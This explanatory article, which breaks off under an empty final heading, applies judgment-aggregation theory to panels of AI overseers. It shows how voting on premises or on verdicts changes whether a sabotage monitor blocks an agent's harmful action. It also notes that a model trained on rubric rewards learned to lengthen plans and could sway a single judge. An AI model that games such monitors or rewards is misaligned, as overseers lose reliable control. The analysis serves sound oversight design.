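# Voting on reasons or on verdicts in panels of AI overseers

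## What does it mean to vote on reasons or on verdicts?

A panel of judges assessing the same action can reach a decision in two ways. It can vote on the verdict directly, or it can vote on each of the reasons that bear on the verdict and derive the verdict from the results. In most cases the two methods agree, but sometimes they give opposite decisions even when the judges' opinions are the same. The study of this problem is called judgment aggregation and is a branch of voting theory. It grew out of puzzles about courts, but the same logic applies to any group that answers linked yes/no questions by majority, including a group of AI systems that check another AI system's work.

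Suppose a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software largely on its own) asks to delete a table from a company's database, and three judges review the request. The company's rule is to approve a deletion only if it is authorised, meaning somebody with the right to order it has done so, and reversible, meaning the company could restore the table from a backup. The judges answer as follows.

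| | Authorised? | Reversible? | Judge's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Reject |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Reject (2 to 1) |

In the first two columns, a majority of judges answer "authorised" and a majority answer "reversible". The company's rule allows deletions that are both, so a panel that votes on the reasons approves. In the last column, two judges reject the deletion and one approves it, so a panel that votes on the verdict refuses. Each judge applied the rule correctly to their own answers. The results differ because judges 2 and 3 object to different things, so each objection loses two to one when the panel votes on the reasons separately.

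### The two methods

The two questions about the deletion, whether it is authorised and whether it is reversible, are premises, which are yes/no questions whose answers help determine the verdict. The verdict is the final decision, here to approve or reject. The decision rule is the agreed logical link between the premises and the verdict. In everyday speech, "approve only if" leaves open what happens when both conditions hold, but in judgment aggregation the panel approves if both hold and rejects if either fails. The agenda is the set of questions put to the panel, here the two premises and whether to approve the deletion. Formal treatments also list the opposite of each answer, so that rejecting "authorised" counts as accepting "not authorised".

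In premise-level voting, the panel takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the verdict from the results. In verdict-level voting, each judge reaches a verdict and the panel adopts the majority verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls premise-level voting the premise-based or issue-by-issue procedure, and verdict-level voting the conclusion-based or case-by-case procedure.

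Judges can reason identically under both methods. A judge who votes on the verdict still has to decide whether the deletion was authorised and whether it was reversible, then combine the two answers. Under verdict-level voting, each judge applies the decision rule and the panel counts the resulting verdicts. Under premise-level voting, the panel first counts the votes on each question, and then a person or a line of code applies the rule once to the results. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the political philosopher Pettit (2001) compares two familiar ways of settling a matter at work. The staff can hold a private ballot on the proposal, or the chair of a meeting can take a vote on each consideration and then announce what follows from the results.

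### AI judges and the reason for panels

An AI judge is usually a large language model instructed to assess another system's output or proposed action. Its operator supplies the material, which for the coding agent might be the command, the conversation before it and the company's policy on deletions. The operator then asks for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Whether the model gives one overall answer or a separate answer to each premise depends on the prompt. A panel can consist of different models, several runs of one model, or models and people together.

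A panel of overseers has more than one judge for the same reason a court does. The law professors Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, explain it with a horse race. One jockey complains that another improperly cut her off, and the organisers put the complaint to three stewards. The organisers want to know whether a foul took place, and they treat the three opinions as evidence about that. A parent whose three children are choosing between the cinema and miniature golf might instead value the children's wishes for their own sake. Kornhauser and Sager call the stewards' task judgment aggregation and the children's preference aggregation. A panel of overseers is in the stewards' position because whether a backup of the table exists is a question of fact.

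The reason three stewards should do better than one is less obvious. Kornhauser and Sager liken each judge's decision to drawing a marble from a bag, white for a correct decision and blue for a wrong one. If more than half the marbles in the bag are white, drawing more of them makes it more likely that most of those drawn are white. With judges who are each right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of nine about 98%. This result, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, requires judges who are right more often than not and whose errors are independent. AI judges built on similar models may well not make independent errors. The result also assumes that the case involves a single question. When a verdict depends on two questions, the panel first has to decide whether to vote on each question or on the verdict.

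### From appeal courts to groups in general

Near the end of the same 1986 article, Kornhauser and Sager describe a criminal appeal in which the two methods conflict. The defendant gives two grounds for overturning his conviction, a coerced confession and improper jury selection, either of which would be enough. One judge accepts only the confession ground, another accepts only the jury ground, and the third rejects both. Each ground fails by two votes to one, yet two of the three judges would overturn the conviction. Upholding it seemed unfair to Kornhauser and Sager, because both of those judges would have reversed if they had sat alone. They also saw some merit in voting ground by ground, since a court that agrees on its grounds can more easily treat later cases alike.

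Most later writers use the example of a contract case, which appeared seven years afterwards in *The One and the Many*, where Kornhauser and Sager (1993) wrote of a "doctrinal paradox". A plaintiff sues for breach of contract and wins only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. In the version in *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004), Judge X finds both a contract and a breach, Judge Y finds a breach but no contract, and Judge Z finds a contract but no breach. The votes follow the same pattern as the database panel's. Two of the three judges find a contract and two find a breach, but two find for the defendant.

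*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016), written for people who build systems of cooperating software agents, explains how Judge Y can find a breach without a contract. The judge thinks there was no contract but that, had there been one, the defendant's conduct would have breached it. Premise-level voting depends on answers of this kind. A judge who thinks nobody authorised the deletion has already reached a verdict, and under verdict-level voting could stop there. Under premise-level voting, the same judge must also say whether the company could restore the table, and that answer may decide the premise for the whole panel. In the database example, judge 3's yes decides it, because the vote on "reversible" would otherwise be tied at one to one.

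Kornhauser and Sager thought neither method was always better. In 1993 they proposed that when the two methods conflict, a court should acknowledge the conflict openly and hold what they called a "metavote" on which method to use. Before voting, the judges would discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the rationale matters more, whether the issues are independent of each other, and how serious the consequences are.

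Pettit showed that the problem also arises outside the courtroom. In his example, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the protection would be effective, and their answers can split just as the judges' answers do. Pettit therefore renamed the problem the discursive dilemma. He preferred "discursive" because the problem comes with any attempt to base group judgments on reasons, whether or not the group shares a legal doctrine. He chose "dilemma" because the group faces a choice between two options with drawbacks, which is not strictly a paradox. If it goes by the members' verdicts, it can reject a conclusion that follows from premises it has endorsed, but if it goes by the premises, it can adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject.

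A year later, List and Pettit (2002) developed a mathematical theory of how groups combine judgments in general. They proved that no method can meet a short list of reasonable-looking demands and still keep the group's answers consistent. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin traces this history in *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018). He notes that the lawyers saw a conflict between two methods, while Pettit recast it as a contradiction within one set of propositions. For the database panel, the propositions would be that the deletion is authorised, that it is reversible, that the panel should approve exactly when both hold, and that the panel should not approve. A majority accepts each of these, but they cannot all be true. The problem then no longer depends on which propositions are premises and which is the verdict. Mongin grants that dropping this distinction may be a questionable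 simplification in law, even if it helps a general theory. The same reservation applies to overseers, because the agent can act on the verdict and delete the table, but it cannot do so on a premise alone.

The pattern is older than any of these authors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions structurally similar problems in the work of Poisson (1837) and the Italian legal theorist Vacca (1921). *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) points to a 1952 paper by Georges Guilbaud, who saw that majority voting on logically linked propositions can produce inconsistent answers.

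### Why verdict-level voting says yes less often

In the database example, verdict-level voting rejected what premise-level voting approved. The reverse can never happen under a rule of this form.

If the verdict is yes exactly when every premise is true, and the judges follow that rule, then whenever verdict-level voting produces a yes, premise-level voting does too, whatever the size of the panel. Each judge in the majority that votes yes on the verdict must have accepted every premise, so every premise also has a majority. The converse fails, as the database panel shows, because premise-level voting can produce a yes when verdict-level voting does not.

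Camps and colleagues write the two-premise case in symbols, which makes it possible to see exactly when the methods give different results. Here *x* is the share of judges who accept both premises, *y* the share who accept only the first, *z* the share who accept only the second, and *u* the share who accept neither. The four shares add up to 1.

- Verdict-level voting says yes when *x* > ½.
- Premise-level voting says yes when *x* + *y* > ½ and *x* + *z* > ½.

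The doctrinal paradox occurs when both premise conditions hold and *x* is at most ½. Then *y* and *z* must both be above zero, so the panel must contain both kinds of partial objector. Adding the two premise conditions gives 2*x* + *y* + *z* > 1. Since *x* + *y* + *z* + *u* = 1, this reduces to *x* > *u*, meaning that more judges must accept both premises than reject both. On a panel of three, the paradox occurs only when one judge accepts both premises and the other two each reject a different one. It therefore cannot occur on such a panel if any judge finds the deletion both unauthorised and irreversible.

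The gap between the methods can grow as the rule gets longer. Suppose the company adds a third condition, that the deletion must fall inside a scheduled maintenance window, and each of the three judges rejects a different condition and accepts the other two. Every condition now passes by two votes to one, so premise-level voting approves the deletion, even though all three judges would reject it if asked for a verdict.

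The proof also works for thresholds other than one half, such as two thirds or four votes out of five, provided that the threshold is the same for the premises and for the verdict. If approval must be unanimous, the two methods always give the same result, because every judge accepts every premise exactly when every judge votes to approve. A company that likes a separate vote on each premise but worries about lax approvals could therefore raise the number of votes each premise needs.

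The proof depends on two assumptions that are safer for textbook judges than for language models. The first is that each judge's verdict follows from its own answers. A model might mark the deletion as irreversible and approve it anyway, and if enough judges do this, verdict-level voting can approve what premise-level voting rejects. The second is that the judges' opinions stay the same whichever way the operator asks for them. A model answering two separate questions may examine the evidence differently from one giving a single overall verdict, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

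### Approval rules and blocking rules

The proof shows that verdict-level voting produces a yes less often than voting on reasons. Whether that makes it more cautious depends on what a yes does under the rule. In the database example, a yes lets the agent delete something, so verdict-level voting is the more cautious method.

Suppose a panel watches the same coding agent for sabotage and blocks an action if, and only if, it is harmful and the harm is intended. One judge thinks both conditions are met. Another thinks the action is harmful but accidental. The third thinks the agent intended harm but chose a harmless command. This is the same pattern of answers as in the database example, with "harmful" and "intended" replacing "authorised" and "reversible". Under premise-level voting, the panel finds both harm and intent by two to one, so it blocks the action. Under verdict-level voting, it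 allows the action by two to one. The same proof applies, with "block" as the yes, so verdict-level voting is more permissive under this rule because it blocks less often. A company that adopted it everywhere as the careful option would control deletions more strictly but sabotage less strictly.

The same account fits the two older cases in which either reason is enough. In the 1986 criminal appeal, the court needs only one good ground to reverse the conviction but must reject both to uphold it. In Pettit's workplace version, the employees will introduce a clocking-in system if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that the others are doing their share of the work. One employee believes only the first, another only the second, and the third neither. Each reason fails by two votes to one, yet two of the three employees want the system.

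| Case | Outcome that needs every condition | Premise-level result | Verdict-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database deletion | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Sabotage monitor | Block | Block | Let through |
| Criminal appeal | Uphold the conviction | Uphold | Reverse |
| Clocking-in system | Do without the system | Do without | Introduce |

In each row, premise-level voting produces the outcome that requires every condition to hold, and verdict-level voting produces the other. The relevant feature of a rule is which outcome requires every condition, not whether its wording mentions approving or blocking. If the company restated its deletion policy as "reject if the deletion is unauthorised or irreversible" and called it a blocking rule, the results would be the same. The majority that says yes to "authorised" would say no to "unauthorised", and approval would still require the deletion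 to be both authorised and reversible.

Under some rules, no outcome requires every condition. Pettit mentions, but sets aside, rules under which any two of three premises are enough. Suppose the company approves a deletion if it passes at least two of three checks. Judge 1 passes it on all three, judge 2 only on the first, and judge 3 only on the second. The first two checks each have a majority, so premise-level voting approves the deletion, but judges 2 and 3 would reject it, so verdict-level voting rejects it. If every answer is reversed, premise-level voting rejects and verdict-level voting approves, so neither method is always stricter under this kind of rule.

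## At which level do AI judge panels vote today?

Most documented panels of AI judges grade written answers for research, and they vote at both levels. Some count each judge's overall verdict. Others use a rubric, a written list of criteria that each judge marks separately. If those marks determine the result, the criteria are premises. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics with language models. It calls a rubric holistic if it asks for one overall judgment and atomic if it reduces every criterion to a yes/no question. Atomic rubrics match the theory of judgment aggregation most closely.

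### Panels that vote on the verdict

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Panel of LLM Evaluators, an early design that later benchmarks cite as a template. At the time, evaluations most commonly used a single large model such as GPT-4 as the judge. The panel instead combined assessments from several smaller models of different families, each of which assessed the output as a whole. Across six datasets, it did better than one large judge at less than a seventh of the cost.

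*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses a verdict-level panel to produce reference answers for testing VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. The researchers began with 590 patient-trial pairs. For each pair, five judges, all GPT-5, read the patient's record, the text of the trial and five explanations from competing systems. Their prompts gave the same eligibility policy in different styles, such as a checklist or a quick screening. Each judge answered "eligible", "ineligible" or "inconclusive" before rating the explanations. The researchers kept a pair only if all five judges gave a definite answer, and labelled it eligible if at least three of them said so. This left 552 pairs, 278 eligible and 274 ineligible. The judges were unanimous on 80.8% of them, split four to one on 69 pairs and split three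 to two on 37.

A patient is eligible only if they meet every requirement of the trial, so the rule has the same form as the one for database deletions. If the panel had voted on each requirement instead, all 278 eligible labels would have stayed the same, provided that each judge's verdict followed from its own answers. Some ineligible labels might have changed, even where the judges were unanimous, because five judges can reject the same patient on five different grounds, and each ground would fail by four votes to one. The high rate of unanimity therefore doesn't show that the two methods would agree.

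Judges can't be assumed to follow their own answers. In another part of the study, the researchers gave single models a value for each condition, worked out under an explicit policy for missing information, and asked for a decision. The models made the decision the policy required in only 71% to 81% of cases.

The panel's verdicts also don't show what some of the disagreement is about. A clinician checked 32 pairs, deliberately chosen to over-represent cases where the competing systems disagreed, and at first differed from the panel on 15. After reading the judges' reasoning, the clinician called ten of these ambiguous, changed four answers to match the panel and stood by one. The ambiguous cases depended on how to treat a requirement that the record doesn't mention. A strict reader rejects the patient, while a more lenient one leaves the question for the screening visit. A vote on the verdict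 doesn't record this dispute about a premise.

Five prompts to one model are also unlikely to give five independent opinions. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that even nine models from seven families supplied only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Panels that vote on each criterion

Microsoft's *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each question has a list of assertions, which are single claims that a good answer would contain. The harder of the benchmark's two parts has 120 questions and 5,414 assertions, about 45 per question. Three judges, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, vote on every assertion. Each judge gets the question, the assertion and the system's answer, and decides whether the answer states the assertion.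 The judges don't get the original file, because experts have already checked the assertions against it. An assertion passes if at least two judges decide that the answer states it, and a system's score is the share of all assertions that pass.

The benchmark has no pass mark for a whole answer, so there is no overall verdict for the votes on the assertions to contradict, and the doctrinal paradox cannot arise. It could arise if a company used the same marks to decide whether an answer was good enough to send to a client.

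*SLR-Eval* (2026) grades how well coding agents review proposed changes to software such as Linux and Kubernetes. Each agent lists the problems it sees in a proposal and suggests revisions. Three judge models compare its list with what the project's own experts said, and each marks every criterion three times: +1 if the list satisfies the criterion, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The panel's answer is the median of the nine marks, so a criterion counts as satisfied only if at least five are +1. The panel gave 39,698 answers, one for each of 23 agents on each of 1,726 criteria. In 86% of cases, all nine judgments agreed on whether the agent had satisfied the criterion.

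A formula then turns the panel's answers into a score. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and related criteria form groups. If a group has three criteria with weights 2, 1 and 3, and the agent satisfies the first and third, the group scores (2 + 0 + 3)/6, or about 0.83. A panel of three models also chose the weights by majority vote, and researchers resolved the ties. The judges therefore voted on part of the decision rule, whereas in the database example the company fixed the rule before anybody voted.

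A third benchmark, *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), combines the marks in the opposite order. An AI lawyer interviews a simulated client and writes a legal memo. Three judges give a 0 or 1 on items such as whether the lawyer asked a particular question. Each judge's marks become a rate, such as the share of expected questions the lawyer asked, and the panel's score is the median of the three rates. If a judge comes from the same company as the AI lawyer, it drops out and the panel takes the mean of the other two rates. The judges answer small yes/no questions, as they do for the Office benchmark, but the panel combines their marks only after each judge has added up its own. This makes the design a numerical version of verdict-level voting.

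### Gates on an agent's actions

No documented panel seems to vote on whether an agent may carry out an action. Published gates, which check an action before it happens, tend to rely on a single judge. *ToolFence* (2026) has one model allow or deny each tool call, which is an agent's request to use a program or service, by comparing it with what the user asked for. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), one model judges whether each attempt by a coding agent to access part of the computer is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. A panel could vote on these two premises separately.

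Other gates leave part of the decision to code. JevAct, the gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026), combines checks in ordinary code with a model's judgments about the conversation, which must reach a set threshold. In *ActGov* (2026), a model only extracts facts, such as whether a value in a command came from the user or from an untrusted email. Fixed rules then allow the action if it is within the agent's permissions and violates no security policy. Because a design like ActGov's already separates extracting facts from applying rules, an operator could convert it to premise-level voting by having several models extract each fact and taking the majority answer.

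The closest example of a panel working as a gate is in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), where a committee of models reviews database code that another model wrote. The committee accepts the code only if every member agrees. Each member gives one answer about the code as a whole, so this is verdict-level voting. If acceptable code must meet every condition, a committee that requires unanimity gets the same result whether it votes on each condition or on the code as a whole.

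The arithmetic of voting in grading panels applies fully to a company's panel of overseers, because it depends only on the judges' answers and the voting rule. Rates of agreement are less likely to carry over. A judge for the Office benchmark compares an answer with a claim that experts have already verified, while an overseer deciding whether to allow a database deletion has to work out from the evidence whether a backup exists. The clinical-trial researchers could leave out pairs on which a judge gave no definite answer, but a gate must handle every request, even if only by passing it to a person. A benchmark also averages thousands of marks, so a few mistakes barely affect the score, whereas one mistaken approval by a panel of overseers can be enough to lose a database table.

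### When the order of combining matters

For some ways of scoring, the level makes no difference at all. Suppose each of *n* judges marks every criterion. Write *aᵢⱼ* for judge *j*'s mark on criterion *i*, and *wᵢ* for the weight of that criterion. A judge's total is the weighted sum of its marks, and the panel takes the mean of the totals:

(1/*n*) Σⱼ Σᵢ *wᵢaᵢⱼ* = Σᵢ *wᵢ* × ((1/*n*) Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ*)

The left side adds up each judge's marks and then averages the totals over the judges. The right side averages the judges' marks on each criterion and then adds up the averages. Both contain the same terms, so the order of adding and averaging doesn't matter.

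Averaging by judge first and averaging by criterion first can give different scores unless all judges use the same weights and mark every criterion. Suppose one judge marks the first of two criteria as met and leaves the second unmarked, while another marks both as failed. The judges' averages are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. The averages for the criteria are 0.5 and 0, so their mean is 0.25.

Majorities, medians and pass marks also break the equality, because each discards information before the last step. Suppose an answer passes if it meets at least two of three criteria, and three judges mark it as follows.

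| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Pass |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Pass |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 | | Pass |

Two of the three judges pass the answer, so it passes at the verdict level. Only the first criterion has a majority, so the answer fails at the criterion level. The mean total is 4/3 whether one averages the judges' totals (2, 2 and 0) or adds the criterion averages (2/3, 1/3 and 1/3).

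Averaging the judges' scores and then applying the pass mark gives a single verdict, but someone still has to set the pass mark. One judge's total is a whole number, so "at least 2" and "more than 1" are equivalent. A panel's mean can be 4/3, which fails under the first wording and passes under the second.

The benchmarks' scoring rules also give different results for these marks. The Office benchmark takes a majority vote on each criterion and then the share of criteria that pass, which gives a score of 1/3. Under DLawBench's rule, the judges' individual shares are 2/3, 2/3 and 0, with a median of 2/3 and a mean of 4/9.

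Zhang and colleagues defend the median as the equivalent of majority voting for scores, since one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot pull it away from the other two judges' scores. They compared it with the mean on 168,383 scores from full panels of three. For the share of legal issues that the memo addressed, the two rules differed by more than 0.05 on 51% of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the choice of rule matters in practice. However, both rules add up each judge's marks first, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of voting on each item. In the example above, replacing the median with the mean lowers the score from 2/3 to 4/9, while voting on each item lowers it to 1/3.

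Because of DLawBench's rule about judges from the same company, AI lawyers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including the top five on the leaderboard, have only two judges and receive the mean of the two scores. Their marks on the expert-written rubrics are therefore the same whether the panel combines items or judges first. The order can change the marks of models from other companies.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

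The two-of-three example is a relative of Ostrogorski's paradox, which Daudt and Rae named in 1976 after Moise Ostrogorski, who had discussed similar problems in elections at the start of the twentieth century. *Two-stage discrete aggregation* (Nermuth, 1992) describes five equal-sized groups of voters choosing between two parties, the Reds and the Blacks, that disagree on three issues. Three of the groups agree with the Reds on two issues each, a different pair for each group, and vote Red. The other two groups agree with the Blacks on all three issues. The Reds win with 60% of the vote, although on each issue 60% of voters disagree with them.

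If five judges replace the five groups, an answer can pass by three votes to two while failing every criterion by the same margin. The example with three judges is less extreme, because the answer passes the first criterion.

*Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making* (Pigozzi, 2005) compares this paradox with the discursive dilemma. In the dilemma the group's judgments contradict each other, whereas in Ostrogorski's paradox the result depends on the level of aggregation. Pigozzi argues that the two problems nonetheless have a similar structure. For a panel of judges the distinction almost disappears, because once the panel has adopted "at least two of three" as its decision rule, it contradicts itself if it passes an answer that it finds fails criteria 2 and 3.

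Nermuth proved that vetoes are the only ordinary rules for yes/no votes whose result never depends on how the votes are grouped. Ordinary rules here are those that treat all votes alike, adopt any unanimous answer and never turn against an answer because it gained support. Under a veto, one of the two answers wins whenever anybody gives it. The veto has to apply at both stages. If one failed criterion is enough for a judge to reject, and one rejection is enough for the panel, then a single 0 anywhere means rejection and the order doesn't matter. In the database example, each condition had a veto over a judge's approval, but the panel decided by majority, so the two methods could conflict.

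The same problem can arise when judges repeat their judgments. Suppose one model returns "satisfied" all three times on a criterion in *SLR-Eval*, and the other two models return it only once each. That makes five of the nine judgments, so the criterion counts as satisfied. If the panel had first taken each model's majority verdict, two of the three verdicts would have been "not satisfied".

Even averages become unreliable if somebody rounds them before the final step. Nermuth gives the example of two students, a woman and a man, with twenty course grades each on a scale where 1 is best. She has thirteen 1s, five 2s and two 3s, while he has six 1s, ten 2s and four 3s. Her grades are clearly better, yet if the university rounds each subject's average before averaging the subjects, she gets a 2 overall and he gets a 1. If it averages all twenty grades and rounds only at the end, she gets the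 1 and he gets the 2.

### When the result is a training reward

Developers also use rubric marks to train models. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's answers receives a number called a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans this way in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. A frozen copy of the original model checked each plan against ten criteria specific to the task. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, and the share of criteria met was the main part of the reward. A panel of stronger models evaluated the trained model, but training used only one grader.

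Their training method compares each plan with other plans for the same task, so a plan's score matters relative to the rest of its group. If a panel supplied the rewards, the level at which it voted could reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the group contained two answers. Answer A has the marks in the table above, and answer B has the opposite marks: judge 1 gives it 0-0-1, judge 2 gives it 0-1-0 and judge 3 gives it 1-1-1. Two of the three judges fail B, but it has a majority on criteria 2 and 3. If the reward is the majority verdict, A gets 1 and B gets 0, and training favours answers like A. If the panel votes on each criterion and then applies the two-of-three rule, the rewards are reversed and training favours answers like B. The mean total also favours B, by 5/3 to 4/3. The choice of level affects one action at a time when the panel acts as a gate, but when the panel supplies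 rewards, it can affect the direction in which the model changes, and the effect can accumulate over many comparisons.

A pass/fail reward at either level also gives the model less to learn from. If every answer in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, so the model can't learn which answers were better. A model that goes from meeting no criteria to meeting one gets no extra reward under the two-of-three rule, but its mean total rises. This is part of what Chen and colleagues mean when they call rubrics a dense training signal. The drawback of the mean is that every mark counts, so the model can raise its reward by persuading one judge on one criterion even if the other two disagree.

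Training also gives the model an incentive to exploit the judges' habits. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues found that the plans became much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on more of the criteria, and AI judges tend to prefer long answers. The researchers therefore set a strict limit on the length of the final plan. Replacing the single grader with a panel might not have solved the problem, because judges that all prefer long answers will reward length whether they vote on the criteria or on the verdict.

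## Can a voting rule keep all of a panel's answers consistent?

A company may want its panel of overseers to log an answer to every question as well as a verdict, so that someone can later see why the coding agent could not delete the table. Under majority voting, the log for the database example would contain "authorised", "reversible" and "reject", which the company's rule does not allow together.

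List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that under every voting rule that meets a few modest-looking conditions, some combination of the judges' answers makes the panel contradict itself or leave a question unanswered. Changing the voting rule, for example by requiring two thirds of the votes instead of half, therefore can't solve the problem in general.

### List and Pettit's theorem

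The theorem concerns any agenda that contains two premises (P and Q), the claim that both are true (P ∧ Q), and the negations of all three (¬P, ¬Q and ¬(P ∧ Q)). In the database example, P is "the deletion is authorised" and Q is "the deletion is reversible". The company approves exactly when both are true, so P ∧ Q means "approve" and ¬(P ∧ Q) means "reject".

Each judge *i* accepts a set of propositions *Jᵢ*, and the panel accepts a set *J*. A voting rule *F* determines the panel's set from the judges' sets, so *J* = *F*(*J₁*, …, *Jₙ*). List and Pettit place four conditions on *F*.

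- The rule works for any judgments that are consistent individually. *F* gives a result for every list (*J₁*, …, *Jₙ*) in which each judge answers every question without self-contradiction. The literature calls this universal domain.
- The panel's answers are complete and consistent. For every proposition *p* on the agenda, *J* contains either *p* or ¬*p*, and everything in *J* can be true at once. This is collective rationality.
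- Judges count equally. If judges swap their sets of answers, the result stays the same, so *F*(*J₁*, *J₂*, *J₃*) = *F*(*J₂*, *J₁*, *J₃*), and likewise for every other reordering. This is anonymity.
- The same question-by-question rule decides every question. There is a single function *f* such that the panel accepts *p* exactly when *f*(*d₁*, …, *dₙ*) = 1, where *dᵢ* is 1 if judge *i* accepts *p* and 0 if not. This is systematicity.

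No rule satisfies all four for a panel of two or more judges. This holds whether the function *f* requires a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity, and even if it sides with the minority.

### The proof for three judges

The database example is enough to prove the theorem for a panel of three. Counting the judges who accept each proposition gives this table.

| Proposition | Judges who accept it | Number |
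|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Reversible | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Reject | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Approve | 1 | 1 |

Because judges count equally, the panel's answer on a proposition can depend only on how many judges support it. The same rule decides every question, so two propositions with the same number of supporters must get the same result. "Authorised", "reversible" and "reject" each have two supporters, so the panel must accept all three or none of them.

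If the panel accepts all three, it rejects a deletion that it finds both authorised and reversible, which breaks the company's rule. If it accepts none of them, it must accept "approve" and "not authorised", because it has to answer every question. It then approves a deletion that it finds unauthorised, which also breaks the rule.

Raising the threshold therefore only replaces one contradiction with the other. The panel accepts all three propositions if acceptance takes two votes, and none of them if it takes three.

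The proof for larger odd panels adds judges in pairs. One judge in each pair accepts both premises and approves the deletion, and the other rejects both premises and the deletion. Each pair adds one supporter to every proposition, so the three counts stay equal. On a panel of nine, "authorised", "reversible" and "reject" would each have five supporters. An even-numbered panel fails for a simpler reason. Its judges can split equally between "approve" and "reject", and the panel must then accept both or neither.

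The theorem doesn't imply that contradictions are common. A company could use majority voting for a long time without encountering one, but no rule of this kind can guarantee that one will never occur.

### Different rules for different questions

Systematicity is the most disputable of the four conditions. List and Pettit present it as the more controversial one, and Mongin (2012) calls it questionable in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*. It requires that the panel's answer to a question depend only on the judges' answers to that question, and that the same standard apply to every question. A company might reasonably reject a single standard, since approving a deletion is a more serious step than finding that somebody ordered it.

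Letting the standard differ between questions does not help if the same standard applies to yes and no on each question. Dietrich and List (2005) call this equal treatment unbiasedness. In *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, they proved that the impossibility remains if unbiasedness replaces systematicity. Their theorem covers the database rule and nearly all the standard examples in the literature.

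One exception is an agenda that asks whether two answers match. Suppose a panel must decide whether one scanner raised an alarm, whether a second scanner did, and whether the two results agree. If the panel has an odd number of judges and accepts exactly those claims that an odd number of them accept, its answers will always be consistent. But nobody would want this rule. If two of three judges think the first scanner raised an alarm, the panel concludes that it didn't, and if one of those two changes to no, the panel's answer becomes yes.

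### Theorems that end in dictatorship

If the judges don't have to count equally, copying a single judge always gives consistent answers, a rule the literature calls a dictatorship. A company using this rule would pay for a whole panel but use only one member's answers. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews a series of theorems under which dictatorship is the only possibility left.

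The argument for three judges and the database rule goes as follows. A group of judges is decisive for a proposition if the panel accepts the proposition whenever everyone in the group accepts it and everyone else rejects it. Under systematicity, the same groups are decisive for every proposition. The panel must accept either a proposition or its opposite but not both, so whenever the judges split into two sides, exactly one side is decisive. The argument also assumes monotonicity, which means that extra support never hurts, so a decisive group stays decisive when more judges join it.

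Some judge must be decisive alone. If none were, every pair of judges would be decisive, because a pair faces only one opponent. In the database example, judges 1 and 2 accept "authorised" and judges 1 and 3 accept "reversible", so the panel would accept both premises and have to approve. But only judge 1 accepts "approve", so judge 1 would be decisive alone, which contradicts the assumption. The other two judges are not decisive, separately or together, so the panel follows the decisive judge on every question.

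Whether these theorems apply to an agenda depends on the logical links between its propositions. A minimal contradiction is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were removed. "Authorised", "reversible" and "reject" form one. Nehring and Puppe proved the result just described for every agenda with a minimal contradiction of three or more propositions.

Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that the monotonicity assumption is unnecessary if the agenda also contains a minimal contradiction that becomes consistent when an even number of its propositions are replaced by their opposites. The database agenda meets this condition, since "not authorised", "not reversible" and "reject" are consistent, but the agenda with the two scanners does not. For agendas that meet it, the only rules left are dictatorships and inverse dictatorships, in which the panel always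 adopts the opposite of one judge's answers.

A theorem by Dokow and Holzman, part of which Dietrich and List also proved, no longer requires the same rule for every question. It requires only that the panel vote question by question and adopt the judges' answers when they all agree on everything. But the agenda must be more closely linked, with a chain of inferences leading from any proposition to any other, even to its own opposite. Each step may use other propositions on the agenda as extra assumptions.

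A panel that ranks three draft answers by comparing them in pairs has such an agenda. "A beats B" implies "A beats C" if B beats C. "A beats C" implies "B beats C" if B beats A. "B beats C" implies "B beats A" if C beats A. This chain leads from "A beats B" to "B beats A", so under these conditions one judge must dictate the whole ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rankings of this kind.

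In the database agenda, "authorised" and "reversible" together imply "approve", and "authorised" and "reject" together imply "not reversible", but no chain of implications leads from a "no" back to a "yes". Dokow and Holzman's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and a rule other than dictatorship is possible.

### A veto on every yes

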